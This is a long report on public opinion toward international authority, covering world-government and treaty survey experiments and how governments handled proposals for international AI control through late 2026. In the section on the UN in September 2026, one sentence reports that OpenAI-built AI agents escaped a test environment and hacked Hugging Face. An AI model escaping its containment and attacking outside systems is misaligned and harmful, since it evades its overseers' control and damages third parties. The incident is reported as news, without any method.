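Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, measured support for a world government, the arrangement that sceptics fear most. Between 2017 and 2021 they surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries that together have more than half the world's population. Each person read one short proposal and chose one of six answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option.

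Some people read about "a world government" with no details, so that they could project their own hopes and fears onto it. Others read about a democratic one, in which "people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections" or in other ways. Others read about one with power over global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments controlled everything else. One version combined democracy with these limits. In the ten countries surveyed in 2021, some versions used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue.

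| Version of world government | In favour, each country counted equally | In favour, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

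With countries weighted equally, 52 per cent of respondents rejected a world government described without details, but with countries weighted by population, 58 per cent accepted it. The population-weighted figures depend heavily on China and India, which have two-thirds of the 17 countries' population but supplied only about 2,300 of the respondents.

With countries weighted equally, making the world government democratic raised support by 19 points, and limiting it to global issues raised support by 18. Doing both raised it by only 21, so either detail was enough for most of the people who could be reassured. Perhaps they had been imagining a despotism, as Kant did, and any sign of restraint helped. But Ghassim and Pauli added only attractive details, so their experiment can't show whether people want these particular safeguards or just like phrases such as "free and fair".

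Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found, through experiments in 17 countries, that most people do not see global governance as highly undemocratic. The promise of democracy may therefore have eased fears about a future world government more than it addressed complaints about existing organisations.

Majorities in 11 of the 17 countries rejected the version without details, but majorities in 16 supported a democratic world government limited to global issues. Among those 16, support was lowest in Russia (56 per cent) and Argentina (58 per cent), and was between 75 and 82 per cent in seven countries, including India, Kenya, Egypt and Hungary. People in more populous, poorer, less free and less powerful countries tended to support world government more. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that people in these countries expect to gain influence, wealth or freedom from it, while people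 in powerful countries expect to lose their privileges. This explanation fits poorer countries' complaints about unequal power in international organisations. Support was often mild, however. In China, 71 per cent favoured the democratic, limited version, but only 6 per cent did so strongly.

The United States was the exception, as most Americans who answered opposed both versions. Seventy per cent opposed a world government described without details, and 55 per cent opposed the full version. The 15-point difference is too large to be chance, so the wording affected Americans' answers too.

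These American figures need qualification. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed the United States between March and June 2019, before the lockdowns and the campaign against the WHO, and Americans never saw the COVID-19 wording. In the American sample, 31 per cent skipped the question, compared with 1 per cent or fewer in every other country except Britain, where the pollster offered a "don't know" option. Counting those who skipped it, roughly 38 per cent of Americans opposed the full version and 31 per cent supported it. Only about 180 Americans answered each version, which implies a margin of error of around seven points, so the 55 per cent might not be a real majority. Ghassim and Pauli add that other surveys have found American majorities for a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems, so many Americans may object to the words "world government" more than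 to the powers.

In all 17 countries, the proposals listed what a world government would do for people but left out taxes, armed forces and the possibility of being outvoted, and respondents read no arguments against them. Some Americans might have answered differently if they had learned that the United States would have about one seat in 25 in a world parliament with seats in proportion to population. The results show that most people do not reject the idea on first hearing, but not that a majority would vote for it.

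### Costs, partners and inspectors

Experiments on treaties test agreements closer to what governments might propose. Many use a conjoint design, in which each person sees two invented agreements and picks one. A computer chooses every feature of both agreements at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers an agreement's chance of being picked while the others vary.

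Bechtel and Scheve (2012) used this design to study climate treaties in *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation*, the working paper behind their 2013 article. They surveyed 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and Britain and 2,500 in the United States, and each person compared four pairs of agreements. Nair and Peyton (2022) adapted the design to agreements on sharing COVID-19 vaccines in *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States*, surveying 1,751 Americans in April 2021. The table shows how changing one feature of an agreement changed the chance that people would choose it.

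| Change to the agreement | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cost | −10 points (from 0.5% to 1% of national income) | −18 points (from $1 to $20 per household) |
| More countries take part | +15 points (from 20 to 160) | +11 points (from 20 to 170) |
| Rich countries pay more than poor ones, instead of paying everything | about +5 to +7 points | about +7 points |

Cost mattered most in both experiments, but people were willing to pay more if other countries also took part. Bechtel and Scheve tested one possible reason with a game. Respondents could win a gift card and decided how much of it to give to another winner, depending on how much that person gave them. People who matched the other winner's generosity were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in a climate treaty. They seem to object to being exploited rather than to cooperation itself. *Improving public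 support for climate action through multilateralism* likewise finds that people support costly climate measures more when other countries are making an effort.

Support also depended on who would monitor or enforce an agreement. In the climate experiment, people preferred an independent commission to governments that monitored themselves. UN monitoring was less popular among people who were not keen on climate cooperation, and it made them less likely to choose an agreement. That strengthens the case for keeping the UN's name off an inspectorate. In the vaccine experiment, the enforcing body made little difference on average, but it mattered more to people with strongly nationalist attitudes, who were less willing to accept outside enforcers.

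A low fine for countries that missed their climate targets made an agreement more attractive in France and Germany but made no clear difference in Britain or the United States. Across the four countries, a high fine reduced support by about 5 points compared with no fine. People apparently want other countries to obey a treaty but do not want their own country to pay much if it fails to comply.

A conjoint experiment makes people choose between two agreements even if they dislike both, so a feature that makes an agreement more popular in these comparisons might not be enough to pass it in a referendum. Bechtel and Scheve therefore also asked people how they would vote on each agreement. *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan 2013) reports that a better-designed agreement turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in three of the four countries. In the United States,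 it raised support from 29 to 47 per cent, still short of a majority.

Nair and Peyton also found that Americans cared a lot about who would benefit. When they had to choose who should get a vaccine, being American rather than foreign raised a person's chances by 20 percentage points, about as much as having a high rather than a low risk of serious illness. Their later survey of 4,214 Americans described an agreement that would cost the United States $25 billion. People chose it 60 per cent of the time if the money bought American-made vaccines, but only 49 per cent of the time if it bought foreign ones. Support was highest, at 62 per cent, if the money bought patents for making vaccines.

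The climate and vaccine agreements involved spending money, whereas a treaty on AI or dangerous research would mostly require countries to give up benefits, such as better medicines or higher economic growth. These losses are harder to express as a monthly bill, but the cost results suggest that opponents would do well to estimate them for each household.

### Praise and criticism

Voters usually hear about a treaty from people who want them to support or oppose it. In *Communication by Global Elites*, a chapter of their book *Legitimacy Politics*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) measured how one sentence of praise or criticism affects confidence in an international organisation. They surveyed about 9,700 people in Germany, Britain and the United States in January 2015.

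A control group rated its confidence in the UN, the IMF and other organisations from 0 to 10. Everyone else first read a sentence in which civil-society groups, their own government or the organisation itself praised or criticised the organisation. Half of these sentences were about how democratic the organisation was, and half about how well it solved problems. The two kinds of sentence had nearly identical effects on confidence.

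Praise raised confidence by an average of 0.240 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and criticism lowered it by 0.277. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude that attacking international organisations is easier than defending them. The evidence for this is thin, because the two effects differ in size by less than 0.04 points. The significance test they cite shows that people who read criticism were less confident than people who read praise, which would be true even if praise and criticism were equally powerful. When the speaker was a civil-society group or a government, praise had a slightly larger effect than criticism.

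The results do favour critics in some cases. Only criticism had a statistically significant effect in Germany, and likewise for messages about the EU. Organisations that praised themselves had no detectable effect anywhere, but those that admitted fault clearly reduced confidence. The WHO therefore probably gained little by defending itself during the pandemic talks, and might have done better to let doctors' groups or friendly governments defend it.

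Government criticism of an international organization changed opinions only among people who identified with a party in office. Messages about the EU and the North American trade agreement NAFTA changed opinions less often than messages about the UN, the IMF and the World Trade Organization. Dellmuth and Tallberg argue that people had already made up their minds about the EU and NAFTA after years of debate. If they are right, the first campaigners to reach the public have an advantage, and opinion of a new AI inspectorate would be easier to sway in either direction than opinion of an old one.

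*Conclusion* (Dellmuth and Tallberg 2023) summarises the book's other experiments, which concern political parties and the design of organisations. Learning what the parties thought about NATO and the UN had larger effects on people in the United States, where the parties are further apart, than on people in Germany. But the US effects were mostly confined to Democrats, so Republican politicians may have less power to change their voters' views of the UN than people often assume.

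In an experiment with invented organisations, Americans had less confidence in bodies meant to fight climate change or promote free trade than in bodies meant to protect peace and security. Germans had less confidence in bodies for free trade or public health. Supporters of a treaty on engineered pathogens therefore have some reason to present it as a security agreement rather than a health one, though how an organisation made decisions and how well it performed affected confidence more than its purpose did.

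### Arguments against the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which more than 120 states adopted in 2017, forbids its members to have nuclear weapons. The United States has refused to join. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested whether the American government's arguments could turn the public against the treaty.

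Herzog and colleagues surveyed 1,219 Americans and gave some of them one of four messages. Three contained a government argument against the treaty, and the fourth, a group cue, told people what others like them think. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) re-ran the analysis in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, got the same results and added separate estimates for men and women. The table shows how each message changed support for joining, in percentage points.

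| Message against the treaty | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and verified | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| America needs its weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| The treaty undermines the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |
| Group cue | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |

Without any message, 58 per cent of men and 72 per cent of women wanted to join. After reading that the treaty was weakly enforced, about 41 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women did. One short argument was enough to destroy a comfortable majority. (The separate figures for men and women come from small groups, and the apparent rise among men in the third row could easily be chance.)

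The argument that the treaty was too weak reduced support the most, although its lead over the security argument is too small to be reliable. Democrats found the argument about weak enforcement most persuasive, while Republicans found the security argument most persuasive. None of the messages was about sovereignty or foreign inspectors, so the experiment can't show how Americans would react to them. But it does suggest that negotiators who remove inspections to placate nationalists may give other voters a reason to oppose a treaty.

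The messages had little effect on what people thought of nuclear weapons in general. Respondents could want nuclear weapons eliminated and still turn against a particular plan for doing so. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons likewise stress in their reply to the replication, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, that support for the treaty can weaken considerably even though most Americans favour eliminating nuclear weapons. The large majorities who tell pollsters they worry about AI may be just as easy to divide over a specific treaty.

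### Hawkish sponsors

People often say that only a hawk can make peace, because voters and senators trust a hawk not to concede too much. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz examined this idea with a mathematical model and historical cases, not a survey experiment. In their model, the president and a few well-informed senators know whether an adversary will comply with an arms treaty, but the senator whose vote decides ratification does not.

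Each politician judges a level of military spending by the formula

U = (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, *f* is the adversary's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about international strength. The first part of the formula is what remains for other purposes. The second is the benefit of being strong relative to the adversary. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves.

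Suppose that both countries spend 25 per cent and a treaty would cut both to 15. If *g* is 1 for a hawk and 0.64 for a dove, the formula gives these values:

| | No treaty | Treaty, and the adversary complies | Treaty, but the adversary stays at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.225 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.09 |

A hawk gains from the treaty only if the adversary complies, so when a hawk who knows the facts supports it, other senators have good evidence that it is safe. They learn very little from a dove's support, because a dove wanted to spend less anyway and gains whether or not the adversary complies.

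A dovish president can overcome this by winning the support of a hawkish senator, usually by promising to spend more on weapons that the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the "ratification premium". The senator's endorsement can reassure other senators even if they know about the promise, because a sufficiently hawkish senator would not support a dangerous treaty in return for the same promise.

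The historical cases fit the model. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush, both Republicans, easily won Senate approval for their arms treaties with Moscow. Jimmy Carter came close to winning enough support for his by raising defence spending, until a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy and the concessions needed for approval too large. Barack Obama secured support for New START by spending on the nuclear weapons complex. But these are only two pairs of treaties, and party loyalty could produce the same pattern. Democrats have generally favoured arms control whoever was president, while some Republicans may simply have wanted to deny Carter and Obama a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that hawkishness and partisan bias may be impossible to tell apart in their model.

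If the model is right, the best sponsor for an AI treaty would be a politician known for wanting the United States to stay ahead of China. The concession needed to win support for it might be more money for military AI outside the treaty, which could cancel some of the treaty's benefit.

### Experiments on AI

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on AI treaties than on climate agreements. In a recent conjoint experiment in seven countries with different political systems and economies, people generally preferred safety to innovation, public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety most strongly.

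These results are more informative than a poll that asks whether people want AI to be safe, because respondents had to weigh one aim against another. They also suggest that goodwill towards international rules extends beyond climate and health. But a preference for international over national rules does not show how much power people would give an international body. A useful next experiment would describe a treaty between the United States and China, vary who inspects the data centres and what happens to a country that cheats, and include the option of no treaty.

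### From a survey to a real campaign

Most people's distrust of international authority can shift, since a few words about elections or the number of participating countries can change many survey answers. A minority is much firmer in its opposition. Even after reading about a democratic world government with limited powers, 24 per cent of American respondents in Ghassim and Pauli's survey strongly opposed it, twice as many as strongly supported it. Better wording or design would probably win over people in the middle but not the most committed opponents.

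It is less clear whether criticism changes opinion more than praise does. Herzog and colleagues tested only messages against the nuclear ban, so their large effects can't be compared with the effect of a good argument in favour. Nair and Peyton tested messages in favour of the United States helping to vaccinate the world. The most effective one, about the economic benefits, raised support by 0.16 of a standard deviation, or roughly a sixth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Messages that warned of Chinese and Russian vaccine diplomacy, or recalled past American successes against disease, had no reliable effect. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the effect of the economic message would be about 8 percentage points, similar to that of the weakest message against the nuclear ban. The generally larger effects in the nuclear study may have little to do with tone, because by late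 2021 Americans had been arguing about vaccines for a year, while most of them had probably never thought about the nuclear ban.

All these experiments measured opinion in the same sitting as the message, so they can't show how long the effects last. Someone who reads a single sentence may forget it by the next day, and in a real campaign the other side's reply could cancel the effect.

Some evidence suggests that the answers reflect more than politeness. Nair and Peyton gave people a $10 bonus and a chance to donate part of it to the international vaccine programme. Among those who had seen no message, the typical person gave half, and 38 per cent were willing to sign a petition asking Congress for more aid. A survey in the United States and four western European countries measured support for a costly global climate scheme. It used a method that hides each person's answer from the interviewer,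 and found no sign that people had exaggerated their support.

Survey experiments also differ from politics because every participant reads the message. Just before the Senate voted on New START, 83 per cent of Americans told Pew that they had heard little or nothing about it. Arguments that persuade survey participants may therefore never reach most voters.

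## How governments have handled proposals for international control of AI

No government has yet negotiated a treaty to limit the most powerful AI systems, so no legislature has voted on one. Governments have instead signed declarations, set up advisory bodies at the UN and opened talks between the United States and China. Since 2025 American officials have objected even to UN bodies that have no power, in language much like that of campaigners who have long distrusted the UN. This similarity does not show that voters' distrust is the reason for the policy.

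### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, the European Union and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks.

Under President Biden, the United States was a leading supporter of UN work on AI. American diplomats drafted the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. That December the US Secretary of State chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, where the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked him for American leadership (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Russia was sceptical and warned against rules led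 by the West, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. The Biden administration also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but only after its negotiators had pressed for more freedom over how to apply it to private companies. The administration never proposed an international limit on how powerful AI systems could become.

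The tone changed within weeks of President Trump's return to office. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created both a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue for governments and other interested parties. Neither can bind a state. The resolution calls for "non-prescriptive" reports from the panel and excludes military AI. It passed without a vote, so the United States did not formally oppose it.

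On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched its dialogue on AI governance, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (quoted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, the administration wanted to work with like-minded nations instead. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no.

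Kratsios explained the reasoning that month in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He complained that "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for bureaucracy and centralisation, and said that in the name of safety they "increase the danger that these tools will be ...". Thiel, who once employed Kratsios as his chief of staff, makes a similar argument, but Kratsios did not mention the Antichrist or a world state. He argued that AI governance "must be local" because different peoples have different needs.

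Parts of the speech are hard to reconcile with the facts. Kratsios accused the UN dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear" when it had held only its launch meeting. Its first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. He also told other governments that joining international efforts would be either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, but a scientific panel that publishes reports is arguably neither.

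Much of the speech was about exports. Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best available technology, and he offered American companies as the suppliers. He announced several programmes to help other countries buy American AI, with some of the money to come from a new World Bank fund. The World Bank is an international organisation, so the administration evidently objects only to international bodies that might restrict AI or lead to the creation of one that could.

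Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, took a similar position later in 2026. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, he called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to do so.

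### The UN in September 2026

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 national statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's new scientific panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access.

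Trump spoke on 22 September, less than an hour after Secretary-General António Guterres had called for more oversight. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he renamed "super intelligence" in the same passage. He added that the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone had once said that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the 2018 UN report Trump seemed to have in mind said that warming could pass an agreed threshold in about 12 years, not that it would kill everyone.

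The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common international standards, quick incident reporting and secure channels for sharing warnings. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to evaluate advanced systems and verify what other states were doing (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Neither man asked for a world authority, but Kratsios warned the same meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

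The companies' own conduct gave sceptics some grounds for doubt. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the days since they called for a slower pace. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that both Trump and Guterres had oversimplified the issue unhelpfully. In his view, Guterres's phrase "killer robots" made it sound like science fiction, while Trump treated it as a non-issue. He thought the useful argument was about which mechanisms would give people control over powerful systems.

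### Washington and Beijing

Three days after Trump gave a speech against a globalist scheme, he agreed to talks on AI with China. He and President Xi Jinping had already discussed guardrails in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "SI" and the Chinese government "AI". They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

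Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear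 weapons, and both governments published that agreement.

At the same summit, Trump repeated his opposition to global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. On the day they met, a new American rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

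None of this goes beyond the lowest two steps on the scale from information sharing to world government. An incident channel could still be useful, because if an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick and credible explanation might prevent retaliation.

### Coalitions without the two leaders

Shortly before the General Assembly met, more than 20 national leaders, most of them European, called for legally binding rules to make advanced AI safer. Neither the United States nor China supported the proposal (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

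On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Without the United States and China, the group can share warnings among its members but cannot restrain a race between those two countries.

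On 23 November Guterres called for agreement within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to secure the agreement. Governments have spent nearly five years on the Pandemic Agreement and still have not finished its annex, so a year looks very optimistic for anything legally binding.

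China says it wants the UN to have a central role. According to China Daily (2026), its ambassador, Fu Cong, promised at the end of July 2026 that China would work through the UN on the major questions of AI governance. At the Security Council in September, he called for better rules, emergency responses and cross-border cooperation, and said humans must always make the final decisions about military AI. He also attacked exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides on technology (Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026)), fairly obviously referring to American efforts to keep advanced chips and their makers out of China's reach.

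China gives up little by supporting the UN while the UN's AI bodies have no inspectors and cannot restrict anyone. China also has many supporters in the General Assembly and would have more influence there than in a group of American allies. A proposal to limit its own AI companies and admit foreign inspectors would better test its intentions. China has so far backed neither the European leaders' request for binding measures nor the much milder Paris Call.

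| Arrangement | What it involves | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | A shared statement about risks | Signed | Signed |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | Scientific reports and annual talks | Let the resolution pass, then opposed them | Supported |
| European leaders' appeal (September 2026) | Binding safety measures | Did not support | Did not support |
| US-China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | Talks, and warnings about incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
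| Paris Call (November 2026) | Outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### Four explanations of the American position

Public distrust of international bodies is one possible reason for the American position. The others are rivalry with China, the interests of the AI industry, and the beliefs of the president and his officials. All four explanations predict that the United States would reject a powerful UN regulator, so that rejection alone doesn't help distinguish between them, though some of their other predictions differ.

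| Explanation | Deals with China | UN bodies | Voters' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public distrust | Few, since many voters distrust China too | Avoid the ones voters dislike | Follow them, including on safety |
| Rivalry with China | Cheap precautions, but no limits that could cost the lead | Avoid them where China has influence, and work with allies instead | Follow them when they favour staying ahead |
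| Industry interests | Anything that does not hurt sales | Accept bodies that help exports, and reject ones that regulate | Ignore demands for regulation |
| Leaders' beliefs | Acceptable if the president keeps control | Reject even weak ones | Ignore them where they conflict with the leaders' own views |

Public distrust could explain the US administration's rejection of the UN only if the voters who count are Republicans. Americans overall view the UN slightly more favourably than unfavourably, while conservatives mostly dislike it. Large majorities in both parties want mandatory AI safety standards, but the administration has not introduced them and relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. For example, an executive order asks companies to let the government review models before release. A president following Republican opinion would probably have rejected the UN but regulated the companies.

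Public distrust also doesn't explain the timing of the shift in US policy. In 2024 the United States was writing UN resolutions on AI, and by September 2025 it was denouncing the UN's role. American opinion of the UN changed very little over those years, but a new president had taken office who depended on a different group of voters.

Trump has not claimed that voters are stopping him from accepting international control of AI. A leader who wants an agreement but fears defeat at home usually says so, as the American negotiators did over the Panama Canal. Trump told the General Assembly "I'm not going to stifle growth" and presented the decision as his own, which in Putnam's terms makes it a voluntary refusal. His private reasons could be different, but there is so far no public evidence that American officials dropped a plan for AI controls because they expected the Senate or the voters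 to reject it.

**Rivalry with China** is a much better supported explanation. Trump linked his refusal directly to the American lead, which he called large and intended to keep. The incident channel and the military talks are the kind of precautions rivals take to avoid an accident, and the new chip rule is what one would expect from a government trying to stay ahead. Rivalry also helps explain why Biden, who introduced the main controls on chip exports to China, never offered to limit American AI.

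China's behaviour also supports this explanation. Its leaders do not face competitive elections or an American-style campaign against the UN, but they have been just as unwilling as American leaders to accept binding limits on AI. If public distrust were the main obstacle, China should have been easier to persuade than the United States.

Rivalry with China does not fully explain American opposition to the UN panel and the Paris Call. The panel writes reports and cannot take away anyone's lead in AI. The Paris Call is among American allies and companies, does not include China, and sets no limits on capabilities. A government concerned only with China would have had little reason to refuse the Call and some reason to join, because its allies' help is useful against a rival. Biden also faced competition from China and still worked through the UN.

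**Industry interests** are harder to test because the industry is divided. The administration gave Altman and Amodei nearly the opposite of what they requested. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump replied on social media that the existential threat was a "hoax" and reminded AI companies of the government's "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them. Trump's view is much closer to that of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, who called the fears overblown (Roytburg). But the government has restricted Nvidia's business with China, which it would not have done if it simply served Nvidia.

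People and companies in the AI industry have funded both sides of the American debate over AI laws. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the early backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Kratsios also argued in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks "entrenches incumbents", meaning that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would put their smaller competitors out of business. That is a reasonable suspicion about any company that asks for regulation, though the narrow ban on biological weapons that Amodei proposed would do little to keep competitors out.

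Industry's influence is clearest in the export programmes and in American pressure on the European Union. In April 2026, Helberg told an audience in Brussels that EU rules were driving American companies away. The companies may not need to lobby hard for this support, because the American government wants to beat China and so already wants them to grow.

**Leaders' beliefs** could mean either the belief that AI is not very dangerous or the belief that no international body should have authority over Americans. Trump expresses the first in public, but his administration has at times acted as if it were not sure. It held up the release of one of Anthropic's models and later asked to review new models for security risks. Trump's interest in joint guardrails with Xi also suggests that he does not think the danger is entirely imaginary. The administration has been much more consistent in the second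 belief. It has talked to China directly, opposed both the UN's advisory bodies and stronger proposals, and left dozens of international organisations that had nothing to do with AI.

Explaining what officials do by beliefs inferred from what they say is almost circular. But the withdrawals from other organisations are evidence of the belief from outside AI policy. The speed of the change in 2025 also supports the explanation, because the rival, the companies and most of the voters were the same as before. The beliefs explain the refusal of the Paris Call better than rivalry does, although officials may simply have thought it a poor text or disliked its French sponsor.

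The most likely account combines two of these explanations. Rivalry with China is probably the main reason Biden, Trump and Xi have not proposed binding limits on AI, and the Trump administration's hostility to international authority is probably why it also rejected arrangements that had no downside for it. Public distrust has a less direct effect. Trump loses no support among his own voters by attacking the UN, and after decades of campaigning they immediately understand a phrase like "globalist scheme". Distrust could become much more important if a later president wanted a treaty and needed 67 senators to vote for it.

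### Distrust that favours restraint

People who distrust international bodies may still want limits on AI companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some of the signatories, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and five Nobel laureates. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter, also signed.

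Bannon distrusts technology companies and the officials who protect them. He has complained that nail salons in Washington face more rules than the companies building AI. In the summer of 2025 he campaigned against a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The White House and much of the industry supported the plan, but the Senate removed it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. In this case, rejecting central control from Washington helped people who wanted more regulation of AI.

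Voters have shown a similar mood in local elections. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Voters who opposed the data centres gave up the investment and tax revenue that the companies were offering.

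People who vote against data centres talk mostly about electricity bills and water and air pollution, so not all of them should be counted as supporters of AI safety. Someone can vote against a data centre for these reasons while using a chatbot every day. A company that loses in one town can also build in another. The votes do show that a promise of economic growth does not always win people over, although Trump's argument about not stifling growth more or less assumes that it does. They also show that voters will limit AI infrastructure when they can make the decision themselves, which they could not do if an inspectorate in Geneva or Vienna made it for them.

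### Whether they would accept an international enforcer

The statement that Bannon and Beck signed does not specify who would enforce the prohibition. Signatories could favor a national law, a treaty with China or a world agency. But an American ban would not stop a Chinese laboratory, so prohibiting superintelligence everywhere would require some way to bind other countries.

Beck's record suggests he would reject a UN agency. He co-wrote *Agenda 21* (2012), a novel in which the UN's environmental programme has led to a dictatorship in America, and *The Great Reset* (2022), whose subtitle refers to "the Rise of Twenty-First-Century Fascism". If he supported one, he would be asking his audience to trust the kind of institution he has warned them about for more than a decade.

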